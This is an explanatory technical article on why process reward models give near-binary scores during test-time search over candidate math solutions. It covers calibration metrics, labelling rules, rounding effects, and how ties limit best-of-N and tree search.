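# Near-binary reward-model scores in search over candidate solutions, and how they are calibrated

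## How a reward model guides search, and what its scores must do

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may give different answers to the same mathematics problem. This variation is useful because fifty attempts often include a correct one even when any single attempt would probably fail. Test-time scaling means using extra computation on such attempts without changing the model. It requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, commonly a second model, called the reward model, that reads a candidate solution and returns a number. When the number represents correctness, researchers also call the reward model a verifier.

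Some reward models give almost all candidates scores near 0 or 1. These near-binary, or saturated, scores limit what a search can do with its candidates. Most research on the problem uses mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Results may differ in other subjects or with much larger models.

### Outcome and process reward models

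An outcome reward model scores a finished solution as a whole. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can also judge an unfinished solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built both kinds from GPT-4. For the outcome model, they sampled solutions, checked the final answers automatically, and trained the model to predict which solutions were correct. For the process model, they paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. They then used each model to select one solution per problem from a large pool. The process model's selections solved 78.2% of a representative set of competition problems, well ahead of the outcome model and of a majority vote over final answers, and its lead grew with the size of the pool.

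Reward models also differ in how they produce their scores. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates discriminative models, which output a score directly, from generative ones, which write a critique or a verdict. A generative model's score can come from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its verdict.

A process reward model scores each step, so a search that compares whole solutions has to combine those scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the lowest. Others use the score of the last step. The choice can reverse a ranking. For example, a solution with four steps at 0.9 ranks higher than one with steps at 0.99, 0.99, 0.8 and 0.99 on the minimum, but lower on the product (0.66 against 0.78) and on the last step.

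### One problem, four searches

One example is a problem that Lightman and colleagues showed to their labellers. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? If the numerator is x, the denominator is 3x − 7. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Easy mistakes include writing the denominator as 7 − 3x, which gives x = 14/11, and expanding the bracket to 6x − 7, which gives x = 7. The scores below are invented for illustration.

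**Best-of-N** is the simplest search. The language model writes N complete solutions, the reward model gives each a score r, and the system submits the solution

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, r^{(i)}.$$

Suppose four solutions end in 14, 7, 14 and 14/11, and the reward model scores them 0.92, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.10. The system submits the first. The reward model is used only once, after all the solutions are written, and only which solution scores highest matters, so a lead of 0.001 would have given the same result as a lead of 0.5.

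**Beam search** brings the scores in earlier. In the version that Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, describe, the search holds K partial solutions, the language model writes M possible next steps for each, and the reward model scores all K × M results. The search keeps the K best:

$$\text{survivors} = \text{top-}K \text{ of } \{\, r^{(i,j)} : i = 1,\dots,K,\; j = 1,\dots,M \,\}.$$

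With K = 2 and M = 2, beam search compares four candidates at the point where the solutions set up the denominator. Two write 3x − 7 in slightly different words and score 0.95 and 0.93. A third gives the denominator its own letter and writes down two equations, which is also sound, and scores 0.90. The fourth misreads the problem, writes 7 − 3x, and scores 0.15. Beam search permanently drops both the misreading and the two-equation approach. Here the scores determine what the language model goes on to write, because the order around the K-th place determines which candidates it continues.

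**Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS)** keeps its options open. The root of the tree is the problem, and every other node is a partial or complete solution. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, describe the usual loop:

1. Selection: starting from the root, move down the tree by repeatedly choosing the child with the best sum of its average score and a bonus for little-explored branches (the PUCT rule).
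2. Expansion: have the language model write one or more continuations of the chosen node.
3. Evaluation: have the reward model score each new node.
4. Backpropagation: add each new score to the running total of every node above it, and update their counts.

Suppose the node "denominator = 3x − 7" scores 0.90. Expanding it yields one child with the correct algebra, at 0.95, and one with the faulty bracket, at 0.20. The parent's average falls to 0.68, so the next pass may explore a different branch even though the parent contains no mistake. A node's score can therefore affect many later choices, including those made elsewhere in the tree. Scores also govern the balance between widening (adding an alternative at an existing node) and deepening (continuing an existing branch). Miyamoto and colleagues use the same scores to set the prior weights in the exploration bonus and to choose the final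 answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that pass the maximum score up the tree instead of the average, and systems in which every node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it.

**Particle filtering** replaces the hard cut of beam search with a lottery. The search keeps N partial solutions, or particles, and computes a weight w for each from its score. It then draws N new particles from the old ones, with replacement, and has the language model extend each by a step. The chance that a given draw lands on particle i is its normalised weight:

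$$P(i) = \frac{w^{(i)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w^{(l)}}.$$

With weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, each good particle has a 45% chance at every draw and each poor one 5%, so a poor particle occasionally survives. Implementations compute the weights differently. *Rollout Roulette*, by Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores before normalising them. If the scores are between 0 and 1 and are not rescaled first, the same four particles get 34.5% and 15.5%, and no particle can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as another. The algorithm in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) instead divides each particle's current score by its score one step earlier, so the weight depends on how much the score has risen rather than how high it is.

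Puri and colleagues argue that this random selection makes the search less dependent on a flawed reward model. But Giannone (2025) reports in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that particle filtering still commits to candidates too early when a process reward model is overconfident about the first steps.

Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, so squaring every score would not change their choices. The sizes of the scores also matter in MCTS, which averages them, and in particle filtering, which uses them as weights. Squaring the four weights above would raise each good particle's chance from 45% to 49%. If a reward model ranks candidates well but its scores are too extreme, it can therefore mislead MCTS and particle filtering without harming best-of-N or beam search.

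### Success probability and rollouts

For a finished solution, "good" can simply mean correct. An unfinished one needs another standard. Park and colleagues define its success probability as the chance that the language model, continuing from that point, eventually reaches a correct answer:

$$p = \Pr(\text{the model reaches a correct answer} \mid \text{problem}, \text{steps so far}).$$

The chance of reaching the correct answer depends on both the partial solution and the language model that continues it. From "5x = 2(3x − 7)", a strong model will almost always reach x = 14, while a weak one may expand the bracket incorrectly a third of the time.

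p can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated by sampling. The language model writes N independent continuations, called rollouts, from the same point, each running to a final answer. If Z of them are correct, the estimate is Z/N. Eight rollouts take little compute but give a crude estimate. It can change only in steps of 0.125, and its standard error is about 0.18 when the true value is 0.5.

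Wang and colleagues used rollouts to label training data without human annotators, and considered two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a step that leads to the right answer in one of eight rollouts gets the same hard label as one that leads there in all eight. They trained their process reward model on hard labels, with eight rollouts per step. They chose hard labels for convenience, since two special tokens could represent them in an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

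PRM scores can thus mean two different things. The human labels of Lightman and colleagues record whether a step is correct and reasonable, while rollout labels record whether it tends to lead to a correct answer. A valid algebraic step that leaves the model stuck should score high under the human labels and low under rollout labels. Rollout labels are better suited to a search in which the language model will continue the partial solution.

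### Calibration and discrimination

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines two properties of a score, calibration and discrimination. A score can have either one without the other. A score is calibrated if the fraction of correct answers among those scored p is about p, and it is discriminative if correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

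If six of ten candidate solutions to a problem are correct, a reward model that scores every candidate 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but picking the top score means picking at random. A second model that scores each correct candidate 0.35 and each incorrect one 0.25 is badly calibrated, because as probabilities those scores should be 1 and 0. Best-of-N with the second model still always selects a correct candidate, because every correct candidate scores higher than every incorrect one.

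Three standard metrics measure this. In the formulas, r is a candidate's score, y is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if not, and n is the number of candidates.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts candidates into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, weighting each bin b by its size n_b:

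$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\bigr|.$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn correct candidate outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, with half credit for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r^+ = r^-).$$

| | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Chance that the top-scored candidate is correct |
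|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Model B: 0.35 or 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 100% |

Model A does better than Model B on ECE and the Brier score, which both treat scores as probabilities, but worse at ranking the candidates, which is all that matters for search. Park and colleagues warn that a model can get a perfect ECE by returning the average success rate for every input. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this because, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, it reflects discrimination as well as calibration, but it still puts A ahead of B here. AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores.

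Calibration is still useful. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ranking in best-of-N and beam search does not need it, but they want it for other decisions, such as how many more solutions to sample or when to give up. Those decisions depend on whether a score of 0.35 means a 35% chance of success.

### Ranking candidates for the same problem

AUROC can also mislead if the pairs come from different problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an easy question with nine correct responses out of ten, where all ten score 1, and a hard question with one correct response out of ten, where all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The correct response scores higher in 81 pairs, the same in 18 and lower in 1, for an AUROC of 0.9. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC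 is 0.5. The scores separate the easy question from the hard one, which doesn't help a search because all its candidates answer the same question.

Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of a language model's certainty about its own text, using five open-weight models and three mathematics and science benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, every measure, on every model, separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the measures were close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones within a question.

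Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that the best-calibrated of four confidence ratings was the least useful for selecting answers. They had nine open-weight models rate their own answers on four benchmarks and used the ratings as weights in a vote. After a one-parameter rescaling, a bare verdict of 0 or 1 had the lowest ECE, at 0.005, but ranked the correct answer higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model assigned to the verdict "1" had a higher ECE, at 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. With ten answers per question, weighting by the bare verdict needed 10% fewer samples than an unweighted vote of equal accuracy, while weighting by the probability needed 46% fewer. These are self-ratings used in a vote, so the percentages may not transfer to a separate reward model in a tree search.

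### Scores that filter but do not rank

Suppose a reward model scores eight solutions to the fraction problem, three of which are correct. It gives 0.99 to the three correct solutions and two wrong ones, and 0.01 to the other three. Discarding the low-scoring solutions raises the chance that a random pick is correct from 37.5% to 60%, but the scores can't help choose among the five that remain. Even the within-problem AUROC hides this. It is 0.8 across all eight solutions because the correct ones outscore the three discarded ones, but only 0.5 among the remaining five.

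Ties occur earlier in the other searches, when several partial solutions share a score of 0.99. Beam search has to keep some of the tied solutions and drop others. MCTS uses the exploration bonus to choose between branches with equal averages, and particle filtering gives the tied solutions equal weights and copies them at random. If the scores differ in the third decimal place, an argmax picks the highest whether or not the difference is meaningful. Rescaling cannot break an exact tie, because any function of the score alone maps equal scores to equal scores.

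Miyamoto and colleagues describe the scores from GenPRM-7B, the process reward model in their mathematics experiments, as often near-binary. With these scores, the tree search could discard clearly poor partial solutions but could hardly rank the promising ones.

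## What reward models' scores look like, and why they cluster at 0 and 1

Miyamoto and colleagues collected GenPRM-7B's scores during search and tabulated their 10th to 90th percentiles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, wrote the solutions with a budget of 30,000 output tokens per problem. The problems came from the hardest level of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a more difficult American competition. Many nodes scored close to 1, while the lower percentiles could be close to 0. GenPRM also often gave scores near 1 to partial solutions that had barely begun.

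Scores near 0 or 1 are sometimes correct. A finished solution is either right or wrong, so a perfect verifier would give it 0 or 1. When the same researchers ran ordinary MCTS with this language model and budget, about 70% of the finished answers were correct on MATH500 and 17% on AIME. A perfect verifier would therefore have given most of the MATH500 answers a 1 and most of the AIME answers a 0. But an unfinished solution's probability of success can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

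The percentiles combine nodes from many problems, so they don't show how often competing continuations of the same partial solution receive nearly equal scores. They also don't show whether a gap between 0.998 and 0.999 means anything.

### Too high, too coarse or in the wrong order

Researchers often call a reward model "overconfident" or "unreliable" without saying what is wrong with its scores. Suppose four partial solutions to one problem, A to D, have the success probabilities in the first row below. The other rows are invented reward-model scores for the same four solutions.

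| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Too high | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Too coarse | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| In the wrong order | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Near-binary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The scores that are too high still rank the candidates correctly, and a suitable rescaling would recover the success probabilities. The coarse scores give A, B and C the same value, 0.57, which is their average success probability. These scores are therefore well calibrated, but they can't be used to rank the three candidates. When scores put candidates in the wrong order, no increasing function of the score can correct it. The near-binary scores are as coarse as those in the third row, and the score for C is also far too high.

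Most published measurements concern scores that are too high, or scores that track correctness poorly. Few measure coarseness directly.

### Measurements of overestimation

Park and colleagues used rollouts to estimate the probability of success after every step of a solution, and subtracted each estimate from the reward model's score. They plotted the differences for two process reward models: Qwen-PRM, trained on labels from human and automated sources, and Shepherd-PRM, trained on automated labels only. They used problems from MATH500, which resemble the models' training problems, and from AIME, which do not.

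The scores tended to be higher than the success rates, and some of the histograms of the difference had a noticeable peak around +1. That peak consists of partial solutions that the reward model scored close to 1 but the language model almost never completed correctly. The overestimation was worse for weaker models and for the harder, less familiar problems.

The histograms show that scores are too high and that hopeless partial solutions score near the top of the scale, as good ones do. They don't show whether the good ones score slightly higher.

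Park and colleagues say one reason for the overestimation is that the reward model's input doesn't specify which language model will continue the solution or how the search will use it, although the success probability depends on both. This explains errors in the level of the scores better than it explains ties between candidates.

Giannone made a similar comparison at a fixed early point, using 1,000-token partial solutions to a sample of 128 MATH500 problems. Scores were consistently higher than the estimated probability that the full solution would be correct. All the searches in that work used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with about 7 billion parameters.

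Giannone also measured the variance of the particle weights in particle filtering on AIME 2024, and found that it was high early in the search. Overestimating every score equally can't cause this, because with softmax weights, adding 0.3 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the normalisation. The early scores must therefore also have differed between particles, although Giannone argues that they should be similar because the first steps are weak evidence of the outcome. GenPRM was also overconfident, but Miyamoto and colleagues saw almost the reverse pattern in it, with early scores that bunched near 1 and hardly differed.

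### How well scores track correctness

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how the link between score and correctness changes along a solution. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write solutions to 23 sets of mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score them. They then computed the point-biserial correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable is yes or no) between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores accounted for about 25% and 14% of the variance in outcome, respectively.

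The reward model had seen GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) in training, and the correlation was higher on these than on the other sets. This difference lasted until about 30 steps before the end, where the correlation was low for both groups of problem sets.

Cinquin and colleagues interpret the decline as a problem of credit assignment, meaning that the reward model has not learned which early steps lead to success. Some decline would occur even with a perfect reward model, though, because the outcome is less certain early on. Suppose that at some early point half of the partial solutions have a success probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. If every score equals the true probability, the correlation with the final outcome is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by that of the outcomes:

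$$\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4.$$

A correlation of 0.37 could therefore come from a poor reward model or a nearly perfect one. Telling them apart requires comparing early scores with success rates from rollouts, as Park and colleagues did, instead of with the outcome of a single solution.

The same experiments give clearer evidence of a ranking problem among finished solutions. On average across the problem sets, at least one of eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, but choosing by the last step's score found a correct one for only 72.7%. Tied scores or wrongly ordered scores could cause this gap.

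The same reward model looks much better in *TRIM* (2026), a paper on sending individual reasoning steps to different language models. There, a solution's lowest step score predicted whether its final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.9363 on MATH500. The AUROC was lower on AIME but still well above chance. These figures appear to pool solutions to different problems, which can inflate them.

A high AUROC also doesn't rule out coarse scores. If a reward model could give only two scores, its AUROC would be

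$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b),$$

where a is the share of correct solutions that get the high score and b is the share of incorrect ones that do. A model that accepted 95% of correct solutions and about 8% of incorrect ones would reach 0.94 with no gradation at all.

### Are other reward models as coarse as GenPRM?

Indirect evidence suggests that some reward models' scores are not strictly binary. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step checking of open-ended frontier mathematics, uses a cutoff to turn process reward models' scores into verdicts. It tuned the cutoff on 100 randomly chosen responses and found that performance could vary considerably with the choice. If a model's scores took only two values, every cutoff between them would give the same verdicts. At least some of the tested models must therefore have given scores between the cutoffs tried.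 Those scores could still be saturated, since moving a cutoff from 0.95 to 0.99 could matter a great deal for a model whose scores cluster near 1.

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series as a finer measure of quality than the correctness of the final answer, and uses both to train a system that picks a language model and a search setting for each question. A solution's score is the average of its step scores, which can fall between 0 and 1 even when every step scores exactly 0 or 1. With ten such steps, the average can take eleven values. A solution with one rejected step gets 0.9 and a solution with two gets 0.8, whereas taking the minimum would give both 0.

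Averaging step scores can make the scores for whole solutions look continuous even when the step scores are near-binary. But partial solutions whose steps have all scored 1 still tie, and these are the ones a search most needs to tell apart.

### Hard labels and cross-entropy

The training labels are one likely reason for the clustering. Reward models that output a score directly usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, give the standard form. For one step with score r and hard label y, the loss is

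$$L = -\bigl[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\bigr].$$

A reward model trained on hard labels (0 or 1) can still give scores in between. Suppose it can't distinguish between 100 training steps, 60 of which are labeled 1. Its average loss is lowest when it scores them all 0.6. In general, the best score for a step is the share of similar steps labeled 1, so the effect of hard labels on scores depends on how researchers assign them.

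Under the rule from *Math-Shepherd*, a step gets the label 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds. With success probability p and K rollouts, the chance of that label is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

The best score under cross-entropy is q, even though the search wants p. With eight rollouts, the values are:

| Success probability p | Average soft label | Chance of hard label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
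| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99998 |

A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would score a partial solution at 0.90 when its real chance of success is 0.25. Partial solutions with chances from 0.50 to 1 would all score between 0.996 and 1. In theory the scores would still rank partial solutions correctly, but small errors in the learned scores would easily exceed such differences. More rollouts make this worse. With 64 instead of eight, a partial solution with a 5% chance of success would get the label 1 about 96% of the time.

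Cinquin and colleagues similarly define the value of a partial solution as 1 if any continuation reaches a correct solution with valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Almost any sound opening has a value of 1 under that definition, so scores near 1 for early steps would be correct, but they would not help a search choose between sound openings.

Overfitting also pushes scores toward 0 and 1. A reward model computes its score r from an unbounded number z, called a logit, and the slope of the loss with respect to z is r − y, where y is the label. With a hard label of 0 or 1, the slope reaches zero only when r equals the label, which would need an infinite logit. A model flexible enough to memorise its training steps can therefore keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme. With a soft label of 0.375, the loss is lowest at r = 0.375 and rises if the score moves in either direction.

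GenPRM's labels follow a different rule. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many incorrect steps have a success rate above zero, because the language model sometimes recovers from a mistake. They therefore compared the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}.$$

The step gets the label 1 if this ratio is at least 0.8. The rates were estimated from 32 to 128 rollouts, with the most used for problems that the model rarely solved.

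Suppose three steps take the success rate from 0.90 to 0.75, then to 0.62, and then to 0.51. Each rate is more than 0.8 times the previous one, so all three steps get the label 1, even though the chance of success has fallen by more than 40% overall. On a very hard problem, a step that keeps the success rate at 0.05 also gets the label 1. The label shows only whether the latest step did much harm, so a score near 1 can predict the label accurately and still be a poor guide to the chance of success.

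Zhao and colleagues then used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to label the same steps, and discarded every solution where the two sets of labels differed on any step. This removed about 51% of the data. The discarded solutions probably included many borderline steps, which would leave GenPRM with fewer examples that call for an intermediate score.

Evaluation may reinforce the clustering at 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues judge whether a step is correct by applying a threshold of 0.5 to GenPRM's score, so 0.51 and 0.999 count the same. They also cite an earlier finding that hard labels train better process reward models than soft ones, which gives developers a reason to keep using hard labels.

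Researchers have tested labels more directly than any other cause, by retraining reward models with other labels or losses. For GenPRM, we infer how much of the saturation comes from its labels based on how Zhao and colleagues built them.

### Success rates from a few rollouts

Scores can also cluster without a trained reward model. For a physics benchmark, Miyamoto and colleagues had no suitable reward model, so they ran five rollouts from each unfinished solution and used the fraction that matched the reference answer as its score. This score has only six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. On difficult problems, most scores are 0. For example, if each rollout has a 10% chance of success, all five fail 59% of the time.

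Ties and reversals are then common. If one partial solution has a success probability of 0.2 and another has 0.1, five rollouts from each will put the better one ahead 49% of the time, tie the two 34% of the time, and put the worse one ahead 17%.

Miyamoto and colleagues report that early scores in the physics runs were often close to 0, whereas GenPRM's early scores in mathematics were close to 1. They used this contrast to explain why LiteSearch, a tree search that stops once an answer scores high enough, reached final answers much less often in physics. They did not test the explanation by varying the number of rollouts, but with five rollouts on hard problems, clustering at 0 is unavoidable.

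Using few rollouts does less harm when the fractions serve as training labels. Individual soft labels are crude. If a step's success probability is 0.9, for example, eight rollouts all succeed 43% of the time and produce a label of exactly 1. But the average of many such labels is still 0.9, so a reward model that sees enough similar steps can learn the right value. It can't do this when any success counts as a 1, because the average of those labels is wrong.

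### A verdict that follows its own reasoning

GenPRM adds another cause through the way it produces a score. For each step of a solution, the procedure that Zhao and colleagues describe is:

1. GenPRM reads the problem, the solution so far, and its own analyses of the earlier steps.
2. It writes an analysis of the new step, including a short program that checks it.
3. A computer runs the program and adds the output to the text.
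4. GenPRM writes its verdict, "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" at that point.

With v for the written analysis and f for the program's output, and leaving out the earlier analyses for brevity, the score is

$$r = \Pr(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem, steps}, v, f).$$

GenPRM's analysis usually determines the verdict that follows. For example, if its analysis of a step that expands 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 14 ends by stating that the expansion is correct, and the program's output confirms this, the next word will almost certainly be "Yes". The score then measures how well the verdict fits the analysis and no longer reflects most of the uncertainty about the step.

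That doubt lies in which analysis GenPRM happens to write. Treating the program's output as part of v, the overall probability of approval is an average over all possible analyses:

$$\Pr(\text{Yes} \mid \text{step}) = \sum_{v} \Pr(v \mid \text{step}) \, \Pr(\text{Yes} \mid \text{step}, v).$$

Suppose 70% of the analyses that GenPRM might write would approve a certain step, and each analysis practically determines the verdict. Averaged over all these analyses, the probability of approval is 0.7. But a score based on a single analysis would be near 1 seven times out of ten and near 0 the other three. These near-binary scores are also unstable, because a second analysis of the same step would disagree with the first 42% of the time.

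Training encourages scores near 0 and 1. GenPRM learns by predicting the next token of example texts, and filtering kept only the examples in which QwQ-32B's verdict matched the label. When the analysis in an example agrees with its verdict, the best prediction of the verdict is a probability close to 0 or 1.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a version that samples several analyses and averages their scores. In the example above, the average would approach 0.7. With eight analyses that each give a score near 0 or 1, the average could take about nine values, but scoring would require eight times as much compute.

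Earlier judgements may also affect the scores of later steps, because the prompt that Miyamoto and colleagues used includes the judgements GenPRM has already made on the path. The labels also depend on earlier steps, since Zhao and colleagues set the success rate to 0 for every step after one from which no rollout succeeded. A single "No", even a mistaken one, could therefore keep the scores of a whole branch near 0.

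This account is an inference from the scoring formula and the training procedure. It can't be the whole explanation for scores near 1, because the two reward models that Park and colleagues tested also rated some hopeless partial solutions close to 1, even though they give a score without writing an analysis first.

### Rounding near 1

Rounding can turn nearly equal scores into exact ties. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, it can represent only multiples of 1/256, or about 0.004. The largest value below 1 is about 0.9961, and anything above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Scores of 0.9985 and 0.9999 therefore both become 1, although the first implies a chance of failure 15 times as large.

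The format's numbers are much closer together near 0. Around 0.001 they are less than 0.00001 apart, so rounding would give the best candidates the same score while leaving the worst ones distinct.

A program can avoid this by computing the probability in 32-bit arithmetic, where the numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, but this does not restore differences already lost in rounding the logits. In bfloat16, logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two candidates' slightly different logits may round to the same value before the program computes a probability.

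Rounding may cause ties in recorded searches, but this is an inference from the number format and depends on how each program stores its scores. Rounding can't create the cluster at 1, because bfloat16 rounds a score to 1 only if it is already above 0.998.

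## What theory says about choosing among tied or nearly tied solutions

When several solutions tie for the highest score, best-of-N can't use the reward model to choose among them. The chance that it picks a correct one is simple to calculate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives one formula for verifiers that only accept or reject solutions, and another for systems that submit the highest-scoring solution.

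### Accepting and rejecting

Suppose a share p of a language model's solutions to a problem are correct. A verifier accepts each correct solution with probability t and each wrong one with probability f, so it accepts a share s = tp + f(1 − p) of all solutions. The system draws N solutions and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system fails. Its chance of submitting a correct solution is

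$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Drawing more samples doesn't change the precision, so accuracy can't rise above it.

For example, let p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Of all solutions, 27% are correct and accepted, and 14% are wrong but accepted, so the verifier accepts 41% in total. The ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. With 16 samples, the language model writes at least one correct solution 99.7% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only about 66% of the time.

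### Submitting the highest score

For best-of-N, Iyengar sorts the scores into ordered bins and treats all scores in the same bin as tied. Number the bins from 1 (the lowest) to B, and let

- c_b be the probability that a random solution is correct and scores in bin b,
- w_b be the probability that it is wrong and scores in bin b,
- R_b be the probability that it scores in bin b or lower, with R_0 = 0.

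If the system breaks ties at random, its chance of submitting a correct solution is

$$P_N = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \bigl(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\bigr)\,\frac{c_b}{c_b+w_b}.$$

All N solutions score in bin b or lower with probability R_b^N. Subtracting the probability that they all score below bin b gives the probability that b is the highest occupied bin. The fraction is the precision of bin b, which is the probability that a random pick from it is correct.

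In the example, the top bin holds the accepted solutions (c = 0.27, w = 0.14) and the bottom bin holds the rest (c = 0.03, w = 0.56). The formula becomes

$$P_N = 0.59^N \times 0.05 + (1-0.59^N) \times 0.66.$$

The chance that all N solutions miss the top bin is 0.59^N, which is only 0.0002 at N = 16. Accuracy therefore converges to the precision of the top bin as N grows. The same happens with any number of bins, as long as some solutions reach the top one.

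Now suppose a finer reward model splits the top bin in two. The upper part holds 50% of all correct solutions and 4% of all wrong ones, and the lower part holds the other 40% and 16%. The upper part's precision is 0.15/0.178, or about 0.84. A verifier with its cutoff below both parts would still accept and reject exactly the same solutions, but best-of-N becomes much more accurate:

| N | One top bin | Top bin split well | Top bin split badly | At least one of N is correct |
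|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.997 |
| Limit | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 1 |

At N = 16, the finer scores raise accuracy from 0.66 to 0.83. With the single top bin, doubling the number of samples to 32 would add only about 0.0001.

A finer score helps only if it ranks better solutions higher. In the "split badly" column, the upper part holds 10% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, so its precision is 0.30. Accuracy peaks at about 0.53 with five samples and then falls, because larger samples more often include a solution from this upper part. If the finer scores were pure noise, both parts would have a precision of 0.66 and the split would not change accuracy.

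Iyengar's experiments include a case that resembles each kind of split. In one, an AI agent had written 22 candidate patches for each of 492 software issues, and the score was a language model's probability that a patch was correct. With at least two candidates, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every acceptance threshold tested, so the order of the accepted patches carried useful information. In the other, a score that combined many verifiers selected correct answers to graduate-level science questions about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for accepting or rejecting with a single call to a judge. The same combined score did better than the judges on mathematics. The combined score and the judges differ in verifier as well as selection rule, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the top scores.

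### How much depends on the tie-break

With the single top bin and 16 samples, an average of between six and seven solutions tie for the highest score, and about four of them are correct. Breaking the tie at random gives an accuracy of 66%. A perfect tie-breaker would succeed whenever at least one tied solution is correct, which happens 99% of the time. The worst possible tie-breaker, which picks a wrong solution whenever there is one among the tied solutions, would succeed 9% of the time.

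Ties can also be almost harmless. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) selects answers to causal-reasoning questions with a score that has only seven possible values, so candidates often tie for the highest score. Always choosing the worst of the tied candidates, instead of the first, lowered performance by at most 0.6 percentage points in seven of eight cases and by 4.3 points in the other. This suggests that the tied answers were usually all valid or all invalid.

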